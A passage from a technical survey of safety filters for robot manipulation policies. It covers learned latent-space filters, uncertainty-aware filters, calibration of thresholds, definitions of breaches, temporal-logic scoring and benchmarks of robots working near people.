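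Moving hazards make the problem worse, because an arm can pass a carton with one detour, but a hand that comes and goes may push it off course repeatedly. Many barrier filters also respond only to the hazard's current position. *VLA-Stem* (2026) notes this about the barrier filter it uses for comparison, which receives exact obstacle positions but doesn't predict where they will go, so its corrections come late and have to be large. The policies also differed, since the sorting policy learned from only 50 demonstrations and was probably familiar with a narrower range of states than π0.5.

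A combination of methods is probably best for the block-sorting robot. A braking shield should be the final check on every movement near a person, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the policy and braking causes only a short delay when hands soon move away. Constraining actions as the policy generates them, or training on varied demonstrations, can steer the arm around cartons and other fixed objects. Any correction must come before the shield, so that the shield checks the movement the arm will actually make.

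| Hazard and task | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A hand that reaches in and soon withdraws | Braking along the path | The robot loses time whenever someone is close |
| A hand that stays in the way | Braking, with varied demonstrations so that a new chunk may go round | Untested; the arm may wait indefinitely |
| A person who keeps approaching | Braking, then a slow retreat that the shield has checked | The retreat leaves familiar states and needs free space behind the arm |
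| Handover, feeding and other tasks with contact | Braking to an energy limit | The limit depends on the body part and on what the gripper holds |
| A fixed object across the path | Constraint inside generation, or a barrier filter that returns to the path | Needs the object's shape and position |
| A long task among fixed objects | Constraint inside generation, with varied demonstrations | Needs access to the decoder and new recordings |
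| A moving object that blocks the way | Whole-arm barrier filter that includes the object's motion and returns to the path | Repeated detours can still confuse the policy |

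## Filters whose boundary is learned from data

All the filters so far calculate a clearance from positions and shapes. For some hazards, nobody can write down that calculation. If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, whether the sweets spill depends on how stiff the bag is, how fast the arm moves and where the sweets lie inside the bag, which is hidden from the cameras. But anyone watching a recording can label the frames in which sweets are lying on the table, and a learned filter starts from labels like these.

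### Building a latent safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for a real Franka arm with two cameras and an open bag of Skittles. The method has five steps:

1. Record the robot, including its failures. The researchers collected 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills.
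2. Train a world model. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state from z and an action.
3. Label each frame as safe or unsafe, and train a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones.
4. Learn a safety value V(z), the worst ℓ that lies ahead if the robot does its best to avoid failure. Training also produces a fallback policy that chooses the action with the highest value.
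5. At run time, predict the latent state z′ that the policy's proposed action would lead to. If V(z′) is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

The classifier is trained to minimise the average of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) over safe frames plus the average of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) over unsafe ones. A safe frame adds to the loss when ℓ(z) is below δ, and an unsafe frame does when ℓ(z) is above −δ. The value follows the same recursion as the safety critic that Tayal and Nambi use in training, except that the world model supplies the next state.

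Step 4 takes place entirely inside the world model, so it causes no further spills. It also lets the filter detect a coming failure before the classifier does. In a simulated task where the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them, the value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier did not detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

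The researchers labelled the candy recordings by hand, and automatic labelling isn't yet a good substitute. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested whether eleven vision-language models could tell if a frame showed a robot disturbing an object it had been told to avoid. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56% of the violations.

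#### Results

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because an exact solution exists for that problem. The filter received only images and the car's heading, yet it classified states almost as well as a learned filter given the car's true position (F1 scores of 0.984 and 0.987). Its fallback policy avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where that was possible, compared with 246 for the other filter.

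In the block task, the filter reduced the share of attempts with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised safe success from 64% to 80%. In the Skittles task, a policy trained on bad lifts spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without it.

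This is a large improvement on a problem that an analytic barrier can't express, but a filter that still allows a spill in 4 of 15 attempts is far from a hard constraint. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance, since the world model, the classifier and the value can each be wrong. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) likewise treats such filters as empirical safeguards.

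### Wrong where it matters most

A learned value tends to be least accurate where the recordings are sparse, which is usually near failures, because people avoid causing them. Step 4 makes this worse by searching for the action with the best predicted outcome. If the world model's prediction for one action is too favorable, the search is likely to select that action.

In a simple example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model without recordings of a car entering one of two forbidden regions. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions rates driving into the region as harmless.

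Changes in the physical behaviour of objects can have a similar effect. The Skittles filter still worked when the bag was a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. In one case it began to override the movement before the spill but couldn't prevent it.

#### Treating uncertainty as unsafe

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, adds a second reason to intervene. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree:

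u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution),

where H is entropy, a measure of spread. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms cancel and u is zero. If each network confidently predicts something different, u is large. The filter then replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant, so a state counts as a failure when u exceeds the threshold ε. The value learned from this margin steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

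The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

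UNISafe prevented about twice as many failures as the earlier filter but intervened five times as often. Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε so that familiar movements rarely count as unfamiliar, which limits false alarms on familiar data but not the number of hazards the filter misses.

Disagreement also fails as a warning when all the networks are wrong in the same way. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks had all learned the normal speed, so they kept agreeing, and the uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

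Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. When recent errors have been large, their filter searches a wider region around its next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds there. They replayed recorded movements in 480 runs on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier filter.

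The filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. It runs at 15 steps a second, so a hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 11 cm between checks. The accompanying theorem also gives a weak guarantee at the settings used on the real arm. For a 10-second run, it allows errors beyond the search region on up to 56% of steps, and this bound holds with a probability of only 75%.

### Learned barrier functions and what can be proved about them

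Another approach is to keep the barrier rule and replace the formula for h with a neural network. If the robot's state x changes at rate f(x, u) under the command u, the network has to satisfy three conditions:

- h(x) > 0 in states labelled safe;
- h(x) < 0 in states labelled unsafe;
- max over u of ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −αh(x) throughout the region where h(x) ≥ 0, so that some command always satisfies the barrier rule.

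Training penalises violations of each condition at sampled states. The third condition depends on the dynamics f, which the developer also has to learn if they are unknown.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) applies this idea to images, again with a bag of Skittles. The filters described so far switch completely from the policy to the fallback, which can make the robot jerk, whereas a barrier allows smaller corrections. The network has no simple formula for a quadratic program to use, so the filter scores thousands of candidate actions, which takes about 10 ms. The filter also needs a value that falls gradually as the robot gets closer to danger. The value from a classifier trained only to separate safe frames from unsafe ones may jump at the boundary, so the method penalises steep changes during training.

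The three conditions can fail between the samples even when the training loss is low. Checking a dense grid of states can rule this out. Let g(x) be the left side of the third condition minus the right side, and suppose g changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every state lies within a distance r of a grid point, and g is at least L × r at every grid point, then g is never negative. The proof requires a valid L, an accurate f and, for most robots, an enormous grid. With ten points per dimension, a car with three state variables needs 1,000 points, and an arm with seven joint angles and seven joint speeds needs 10¹⁴.

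Formal verification covers every state in a region without having to test points on a grid. Many networks consist of units that are either off or linear, so once a solver fixes which units are on, the network is a linear function that the solver can check exactly. A network with 30 such units has up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, on-off combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them early, but the method still works best on small networks with few inputs. It also assumes that the equations for the robot's motion are correct, or wrong by no more than a known amount.

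Neither method extends easily to camera images. The latent state in the Skittles experiment has about 98,000 numbers, and no equation describes the possible images of a person at a table. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), a proof about latent states applies to the real robot only with two extra margins, one for the world model's prediction error and one for how much safety can differ between real situations that the encoder maps to the same latent state. The robot can't calculate either margin because it doesn't know the true state.

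### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal calibration is a statistical alternative that works with any score, however large the network that computes it. The developer uses known unsafe actions to decide how low the filter's threshold must be, whereas the earlier use of conformal prediction turned tracking errors into a radius around a person.

Suppose the filter gives each proposed action a danger score from 0 to 1, and the developer wants it to miss at most 5% of unsafe actions. The developer has 200 held-out trajectories, meaning that neither the networks nor the score learned from them, and each contains at least one unsafe action. The threshold follows in four steps:

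1. Choose one unsafe action at random from each trajectory. Neighbouring actions in one trajectory resemble each other, so using them all would overstate the amount of evidence.
2. Score the 200 actions and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = 0.05 × (200 + 1) = 10.05 and round down to 10.
4. Use the 10th smallest score as the threshold. If that score is 0.37, the filter refuses every action that scores 0.37 or more.

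Nine of the 200 unsafe actions score below 0.37, so the filter would have missed them. A new unsafe action is equally likely to land in any of the 201 places in the ranking, and the filter misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest ten. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 10/201, or 4.98%.

Only unsafe examples count toward the sample size. If 40 of the 200 trajectories contain an unsafe action, k is 0.05 × 41 = 2.05, which rounds down to 2, so the threshold is the second smallest score. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 unsafe examples, which are very hard to collect when the unsafe event is a robot arm reaching a person.

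The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the 200 scores are independent, about one set in ten gives a filter whose true miss rate is above 7%. The 5% also applies to single actions, so if a policy proposes 20 unsafe actions in a day, the filter could miss one of them on average.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which here means that new unsafe actions come from the same mixture of situations as the calibration examples. Installing the filter can break this assumption because, as Cao and Bansal point out, its recovery movements take the robot to places that may be missing from the calibration data. A new policy, room or kind of glove can also break it.

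Even when the assumption holds, a filter can miss one type of hazard much more often than its average miss rate suggests. Mootz and colleagues calibrated three filters to a target miss rate of 2% in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and one movable block. A filter built on an ordinary world model missed 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder, trained without the safety labels, had discarded it. When the researchers moved only the block, the latent state barely changed.

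A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels reduced the miss rate for the block to 2.9%. It also reduced the share of safe actions that the filter refused from 30% to 16%. For a robot near people, this suggests training an encoder specifically for the filter and calibrating the filter separately on hazards that involve people. Otherwise, many easy cases with furniture could hide a poor result for hands.

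### When a learned boundary adds anything

The two kinds of boundary need different information and fail in different ways:

| | Analytic barrier | Learned boundary |
|---|---|---|
| What the team must measure | Positions and shapes of the arm and the person, delays, braking | Labelled recordings that include failures; at run time, only the sensor data the networks use |
| What it must assume | Limits on measurement error, human speed and braking distance | The latent state retains the hazard, the world model is accurate near the boundary, and new hazards resemble the calibration examples |
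| What happens when an assumption fails | A position error reduces the real clearance by about the same distance; a missed hand removes the protection | The value can be wrong by any amount, and the filter may confidently accept an unsafe action |

*SafeDojo* argues that analytic barriers need precise geometry and camera calibration, which is impractical for robots in open environments. That objection is fair for a cluttered kitchen, but a learned filter needs examples of the harm it is meant to prevent. A laboratory can spill Skittles 150 times to collect examples, but examples of an arm hitting people would have to come from dummies or simulation. If the label is "closer than 50 cm", someone also has to measure the distance.

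Tabbara and colleagues tested a learned filter on a rule of this form. Its training signal was the distance to named objects minus a limit, and its input was the internal features of the VLA π0.5 instead of measured positions. In a simulated pick-and-place task without people, the robot collided with a forbidden object in 76% of episodes without the filter and 46% with it. The collision rate was also 46% when the filter received the objects' true positions, so better perception alone would probably not have helped much. In a separate test, replacing the objects with ones absent from training raised the collision rate from 26% to 52%.

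Analytic filters given exact positions still had collisions in about a fifth of SafeLIBERO episodes, and the tests differ too much to compare the figures directly. But failures are much easier to diagnose in an analytic filter than in a neural network, because engineers can look for specific faults such as an unguarded elbow or a missing velocity term.

A learned boundary is a poor replacement for the formula that gives the distance between an arm and a person, but it can still be useful where the robot's own movement is hard to model. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Li, 2026) combines the ordinary rule of distance minus a margin with a learned model of how a humanoid's whole walking system responds to speed and turning commands. In tests with plastic bins as obstacles, the robot collided least often when the filter used both a camera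 and a laser scanner.

A learned boundary also helps when the harm isn't a matter of distance, as with the Skittles. The same punch is acceptable when aimed at a punchbag and unacceptable when aimed at a person. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CSF*, handle this by having a motion generator produce one safe and one unsafe example of a movement. They measure how far a proposed movement x lies along the line from the safe example to the unsafe one:

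m(x) = −(x − x_safe) · (x_unsafe − x_safe) / ‖x_unsafe − x_safe‖.

A barrier then keeps m from becoming negative, but only when the command or the camera indicates that the rule applies. This reduced dangerous movements by up to 90% and preserved 88 to 100% of harmless ones. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user use an image to specify what to avoid, without retraining the filter.

In the block-sorting scene, a learned filter might keep the arm from tipping over the person's cup while the analytic filter enforces the 50 cm keep-out distance. The analytic filter should come last and check the learned filter's fallback actions as well as the policy's, because the movement that best prevents a spill may swing the cup quickly towards the person.

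## Scoring a test: what counts as a breach

Every result so far depends on what the researchers counted as a breach. Agarwal and Raghunathan scored their moving-hazard test, which protected objects, in two ways. The percentages below come from the same episodes:

| What counts as a breach | No filter | AEGIS | Their filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object shifts by more than 1 mm | 65.62% | 35.74% | 27.27% |
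| The object shifts and the simulator also records contact with the robot | 53.85% | 23.61% | 13.17% |

Their filter removed 58% of breaches by the first criterion, which comes from SafeLIBERO, and 76% by the second. Contact was involved in 82% of the shifts without the filter but only 48% with it. In the rest, the robot disturbed the object without touching it, perhaps by pushing something else into it. The methods rank the same under both criteria, so the choice of criterion matters little for picking a filter but a great deal for estimating how often the robot will hit things.

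### Four definitions

Contact seems the simplest definition of a breach, but testers still have to decide how to detect it. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six agents that steer a simulated robot through houses by following written instructions. Some navigation software infers a collision when the robot fails to move, but in the usual simulator setting a robot that hits a wall slides along it and keeps moving. The inference therefore missed 78 to 88% of the episodes in which the simulator had flagged a blocked step. For one agent, 6.4% of successful episodes included a collision by the inferred measure and 41.7% by the simulator's flag. Turning sliding off lowered success rates by 12 to 36 percentage points, so testers should also report what the simulator does after a collision.

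Displacement of the protected object is easy to measure and, for a vase, close to the actual harm. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but when Agarwal and Raghunathan raised it from 1 mm to 10 mm in their test with stationary objects, the benefit of guarding the forearm and wrist as well as the gripper fell only from 6.12 to 5.12 percentage points. Displacement is useless for people, because a hand reaching for a cup moves much more than 1 mm without the robot touching it.

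A third option is to measure the distance between the robot and the person. Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *HARP-Bench*, did this in 37 simulated tasks with an animated person at the table. They compared four learned policies and a scripted expert that knew the person's position and next action:

| Policy | Task completed without contact | Episodes with contact | Closest distance, averaged over episodes | Time closer than 10 cm |
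|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT (imitation) | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy (imitation) | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
| π0 (VLA) | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
| SmolVLA (VLA) | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |
| Scripted expert | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |

Diffusion Policy has the second-lowest contact rate but spends the most time close to the person. π0 spends less time there but has the smallest average closest distance. The expert never touches anyone, yet it would fail a hard 10 cm limit, partly because some tasks involve handing objects over. The average closest distance is also a poor measure of safety, because one episode at 30 cm can offset another at 1 cm.

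Zhou and colleagues point out that 10 cm is their own convention and does not depend on speed. The rule for people in ISO 10218-2 does. Under that rule, a breach occurs when the robot is moving and the distance d is smaller than the protective separation distance S at its current speed. With the values from the earlier worked example, the formula becomes

S(v) = 0.49 + 0.79v + 0.2v², in metres.

The four definitions can disagree about the same event:

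| Event | Contact | Hand displaced | Closer than 50 cm | Separation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm moves at 1 m/s, 1.2 m from a person | no | no | no | breach |
| The arm has stopped, and a person reaches out and touches it | breach | unclear, since the hand moved itself | breach | no |
| The arm pushes a box against a resting hand | no | breach | breach | breach |
| The moving arm brushes a hand without shifting it | breach | no | breach | breach |

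For a robot near people, the separation rule should be the main criterion, because it is the only one of the four that matches the standard. It also flags a dangerous approach even if the person steps back in time. Testers should count contact with a moving arm separately, as the most serious kind of breach. They also need to publish the values they put into S, because reducing the margin from 25 to 10 cm, for example, would improve every result by 15 cm without changing the robot.

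### Scoring a whole run with temporal logic

A test run produces thousands of distance readings, and the tester needs a rule that converts them into one verdict. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such rules. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) credits it to Maler and Nickovic, who published it in 2004. An STL formula combines inequalities on measured signals using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually", both within a stated interval. In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026), "always safe" is shorthand for "not eventually unsafe".

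The keep-out rule for a run of length T is

G_[0,T] ( the arm is moving ⇒ d(t) − S(v(t)) ≥ 0 ).

STL also gives each run a robustness value ρ, which measures how far the run was from the opposite verdict. For a single inequality, ρ is the margin, here d − S. "Always" takes the smallest value over the run. Steps on which the arm is still satisfy the rule automatically, so they can't lower the result. Suppose a person walks up to the table while the arm slows down:

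| Time | Distance d | Arm speed v | Required distance S | Margin d − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.60 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.48 m | +0.12 m |
| 0.2 s | 1.30 m | 0.8 m/s | 1.25 m | +0.05 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.98 m | 0.6 m/s | 1.04 m | −0.06 m |
| 0.6 s | 0.76 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.66 m | +0.10 m |
| 0.8 s | 0.45 m | 0 | none | satisfied |

The smallest margin, ρ, is −0.06 m, so the run is a breach. At 0.4 s the arm was nearly a metre away, but still 6 cm too close for its speed. Under a fixed 50 cm rule, this run would also be a breach, but at 0.8 s, after the arm had stopped. The average margin over the four moving steps is +5 cm, which would hide the breach.

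The same language can express deadlines. For example, G( a hand is within 60 cm ⇒ F_[0,0.3] the arm is still ) requires the arm to stop within 0.3 s whenever a hand comes within 60 cm.

The robustness value records only the worst moment of a run. A run that dips to −6 cm once gets the same value as one that stays there for a minute, so testers should also report how long breaches last. A log misses whatever happens between its readings, so the log of a real test needs an entry every few milliseconds.

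### SafeVLA-Bench

The largest published application of this scoring to VLAs is SafeVLA-Bench. Fan and colleagues took two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchens, and left the tasks and success rules unchanged. They recorded 22,500 episodes from 24 policies, three of which ran on both benchmarks, making 27 entries. They then checked each episode against up to eight STL rules:

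- three limits of 200 N on contact forces;
- a limit of 5 mm on the movement of objects the robot should leave alone;
- a limit of 15° on the tilt of a carried object;
- a limit of 2 cm on how far a held object may slip;
- a limit of 87 N·m on joint torque;
- a ban on the arm hitting itself.

A rule applies only where the robot can obey it and still do the task. The tilt limit, for instance, doesn't apply when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

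The fifteen policies mentioned earlier, which had success rates above 90% but broke a rule in 18 to 28% of episodes, all ran on the tabletop tasks. In the kitchens, 38 to 56% of successful runs included a violation. The most successful kitchen policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of its tasks but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

To measure severity, Fan and colleagues divide the depth of each violation by a fixed scale and cap the result at 1:

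severity = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / Δ).

For contact force, Δ is 200 N, so a contact of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 400 N or more scores 1. Each episode gets the score of its worst violation. In the kitchens, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes (12.3% of runs) but the highest average severity.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the thresholds. Halving the force limit to 100 N raised the average share of unsafe tabletop episodes from 22% to 39%, and relaxing it to 500 N lowered the share to 13%. Many force violations were also very short, and 64% of the tabletop ones disappeared when the force had to stay above the limit for two consecutive steps (0.1 s). Even under this rule, the policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 10 to 22% of episodes. The gap between success and safety therefore remains, but the exact figure of 18 to 28% depends on the chosen limits.

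Some of the violations may come from the tasks. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. A tester who sees such a result should check whether the task can be done without breaking the rule, though Fan and colleagues say the result doesn't prove the violation was unavoidable.

None of these rules measures distance to a person, because the scenes contain no people. The 200 N limit is based on the ISO limits for contact with human bodies, but here it mostly applies to collisions with furniture. The scoring method would work for a keep-out test if someone added simulated people and recorded their distance from every part of the arm.

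### Numbers to report together

A robot can avoid every breach by never moving, so a low breach rate alone doesn't show that it is safe. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies on 97 simulated tasks with objects. One policy, GR00T, had the lowest rate of hazards left behind after the task, at 39%, but it completed only 11% of all tasks. It may have looked safer on this measure because it rarely got far enough to leave a hazard.

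The success rate alone is just as misleading. Averaged over the four policies, the robot completed 33.7% of all tasks but only 9.8% of all tasks safely, so about 71% of its successes were unsafe.

Breach rate, task success and safe success together determine how often each of the four possible outcomes occurred. For Agarwal and Raghunathan's moving-hazard test, with the 1 mm criterion, they give:

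| Outcome | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no breach | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Completed, with a breach | 33.6% | 11.0% |
| Failed, no breach | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| Failed, with a breach | 32.0% | 16.3% |

Total task success hardly changed, at 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it. But unsafe successes fell by two thirds, and failures without a breach more than quadrupled. A reader who saw only the total success rates might miss both changes.

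Two more numbers are necessary, severity and the filter's interventions:

| Number | What it hides when reported alone |
|---|---|
| Breach rate | Whether the robot did any work, and whether breaches were slight or serious |
| Task success | Breaches on the way to the goal |
| Safe success | Whether the other runs ended in a harmless stop or a collision |
| Severity | How often breaches happen; an average over all runs also mixes rare deep breaches with frequent shallow ones |
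| Interventions by the filter | Whether they were necessary, and how much each one changed the action |

Measuring severity can show a benefit that the breach rate doesn't capture. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's test with stationary objects, the median displacement was 147.7 mm without a filter and 32.5 mm in the collisions that still happened with the forearm and wrist guarded. For keep-out tests around people, Marvel (2013), in *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces*, proposes measuring severity as the percentage of volume penetration when the protective regions around the robot and an obstacle collide. This complements depth in centimetres, because a fingertip and a whole forearm can enter a region to the same depth.

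The intervention count shows how much the result depends on the filter. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter changed about a quarter of all control steps. If a later policy reaches the same breach rate while the filter changes 2% of steps, it has learned to keep clear by itself and will probably lose less time. The count should separate stops, small corrections and steps without a safe solution.

Some tests end the episode at the first breach, so they can't measure how severe the breach would have become. Suppose an arm enters the keep-out region at 0.5 m/s and the test logs the arm's position 20 times a second. If the episode ends at the first reading inside the region, the recorded depth is at most 2.5 cm, even if the arm would have gone on to hit the hand.

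The score also depends on whether a test counts time steps in collision or separate collisions. Pham and colleagues added a simple collision guard to one of their agents, and the number of time steps in collision fell by 83%, from 18.1 to 3.2 per episode. The number of separate collisions stayed about the same, at 2.60 and 2.65. The guard mostly stopped the robot from pressing against the same wall for a long time. Shorter contact would be a real improvement near a person, but the robot would still have hit them about as often.

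### A test protocol

The following procedure avoids most of these problems:

1. **Fix the definition before the first run.** It should state the values in S, the parts of the arm it covers and whether it includes the object in the gripper. Each threshold needs a physical reason. Fan and colleagues left a ninth rule out of their scores because they had borrowed its limit from a different physical quantity.
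2. **Run every episode twice, with and without the filter.** Both runs should use the same starting positions, the same movement of the person and the same random seed for the policy. For one agent, Pham and colleagues' paired runs showed that the guard turned 173 failures into successes and 46 successes into failures. The overall success rate shows only the net gain of 6.9 percentage points.
3. **Use the same policy without its filter as the baseline.** If the filter comes with its own motion controller, add a third set of runs with that controller and the filter switched off, as in the PACS tests.
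4. **Give every method the same time limit, and keep recording after a breach and after success.** Luo and colleagues let the simulation continue for five seconds after the robot reached its goal, to catch objects that fell late. They held the robot still during this time, but a keep-out test should let the arm return to its resting position, since it may pass the person on the way.
5. **Log the true clearance with a sensor that the filter does not use.** The log should also contain the arm's speed, the nominal action, the executed action and the reason for each intervention.
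6. **Check the scoring program.** Luo and colleagues compared theirs with human judgements of 240 videos. It found 98.8% of the violations that people saw, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. People can't reliably see a 1 cm shortfall on video, though, so a keep-out test should also check the program against measured distances.

Pairing is harder when people are involved. A volunteer can't repeat a reach exactly, so a dummy hand on a motorised rail is better for the main comparison. The test can also continue after a breach, which would be unacceptable with a real hand. Even a simulated person may not behave the same way in both runs. In *HARP-Bench*, some of the person's actions begin when the gripper reaches a certain place, so a filter that delays the gripper also delays the person. The tester should log when each action starts.

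The independent sensor is probably the most important item on the list. If the filter misclassifies a gloved hand as part of the table, its own log will record no breach even when the arm hits the hand. A simulator can supply exact distances, but on a real robot the tester needs motion capture or separate calibrated cameras. StandICT.eu, a European standardisation project, lists a validation protocol that uses a high-speed camera to check whether the safety system prevents collisions in a set of hazardous situations. The project's entry for *RIA TR R15.1006-202X* describes an American technical report, still in development, on how to validate separation distances and measure the speeds and positions of robots, workpieces and obstacles.

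Such measurements take effort, and researchers often skip them. Zhou and colleagues excluded the condition with a person working beside the robot from their real-world trials because their equipment couldn't measure the separation precisely. The reference sensor has errors too. If it is accurate to 2 cm, the tester can't tell whether a run with a worst margin between −2 and +2 cm was a breach. The tester should count such runs as breaches, or at least report how many there were.

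## Testing outside the training distribution

A robot can pass every run of that protocol and still breach the limit the first time someone approaches the table wearing rubber gloves. Testers can't try every possible change, so they should choose changes that stress different parts of the system.

### Sorting changes by what they break

Tsai and colleagues sort unfamiliar conditions by source: the surroundings, the robot's own state and history, its commands, a faulty component, or physical conditions such as a slippery floor. For a keep-out limit, it is more useful to sort them by which part of the system stops working, because the filter's guarantee depends on only some parts.

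A reworded instruction or a patterned tablecloth mainly affects the policy. The arm may reach for the wrong block, but a filter that calculates clearance from measured positions still stops it at the same distance. Glare, a box in front of the hand or an unfamiliar glove affects perception, which can cause errors in both the policy and the filter if they share a camera. A heavy load, worn brakes or added delay makes the arm move differently than the filter's model predicts, even though the measured positions remain correct.

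Errors in the motion model can be large. In the earlier worked example, an arm moving at 1 m/s needed a separation distance of 1.48 m. If a heavy load cuts the arm's braking deceleration from 2.5 to 1.5 m/s², the required distance rises to 2.04 m. An extra delay of 100 ms adds 26 cm, slightly more than the entire margin for sensing error.

The matrix below gives one test for each combination, followed by the sign that something has failed:

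| Part affected | Change in the surroundings | Change in the person | Change in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A patterned tablecloth. Sign: more filter interventions and failed tasks | The same request in other words. Sign: the arm goes to the wrong block | An unusual starting pose. Sign: the arm keeps repeating a blocked movement |
| Perception | A lamp shining into the camera. Sign: the hand's estimated position jumps or disappears | A rubber glove. Sign: the filter logs more clearance than the reference sensor | A camera knocked 2° out of line. Sign: a steady offset from the reference sensor, about 3.5 cm at 1 m |
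| Motion model | A slippery floor under a mobile robot. Sign: a longer braking distance | A reach faster than the assumed speed. Sign: the arm stops on time but too close | The heaviest load at full stretch. Sign: the arm stops later than calculated |

Failures in the top row should delay the task without reducing clearance. If a new tablecloth reduces the clearance measured by the reference sensor, the filter depends on something it shouldn't. AEGIS, for example, selects its obstacle from the instruction and the image, so a reworded request could make it select the wrong obstacle. An instruction to lift something heavy can also change the motion model.

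### *LIBERO-Safety* and its simulated hands

*LIBERO-Safety* is one of the few benchmarks that test VLAs around human hands. It has 75 simulated tasks in five suites, each with three levels of difficulty. Four suites involve movement: grasping objects safely, interacting with a simulated person, avoiding objects on a table, and avoiding a hand that holds an object. The fifth tests whether models refuse harmful instructions.

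In the hand-avoidance suite, the hand stays still at the easiest level, moves at the middle one, and holds an unfamiliar object in an unfamiliar posture at the hardest. A motion planner produced 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for the two easier levels of the movement suites, and people screened them. The hardest level was withheld from this training data, although a model's original training may have included similar objects and hands.

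They then fine-tuned eight VLAs and ran 150 episodes per policy at each level of each suite. An episode ended as a failure at the first violation, so the figures below are rates of safe success, in per cent:

| Policy | Hand avoidance: still hand | Hand avoidance: moving hand | Hand avoidance: withheld level | Grasping: usual pose | Grasping: shifted object | Grasping: withheld level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
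| π0.5 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 51.3 | 78.7 | 59.3 | 35.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.3 | 50.7 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 79.3 | 1.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 64.7 | 51.3 | 19.3 |

For π0.5, unfamiliar hands lowered success by 4 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. Unfamiliar object orientations cut its grasping success by more than half. Hands may have had less effect because one wide detour works for many hand postures, whereas a grasp has to match the object's orientation. OpenVLA-OFT was the best of the three models with familiar still hands and the worst with unfamiliar ones, so rankings may change between familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

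Safety can also worsen with little change in the success rate. In the tabletop suite, which protects objects, the researchers changed one condition at a time for π0.5. Rearranging the layout raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, while success fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%. Changing the camera view or starting pose raised the collision rate to 4.7%, while success improved slightly.

Adding demonstrations reduced collisions less than might be expected. On the withheld hand level, increasing the demonstrations from 50 to 500 per task lowered π0.5's collision rate from 12.7% to 10.0%. With 150 episodes each, that would be 19 collisions versus 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenVLA-OFT improved more, from 20.0% to 11.7%. A motion planner that knew the exact scene had no collisions and completed 87% of the tasks, so most of the scenes can be solved without a collision.

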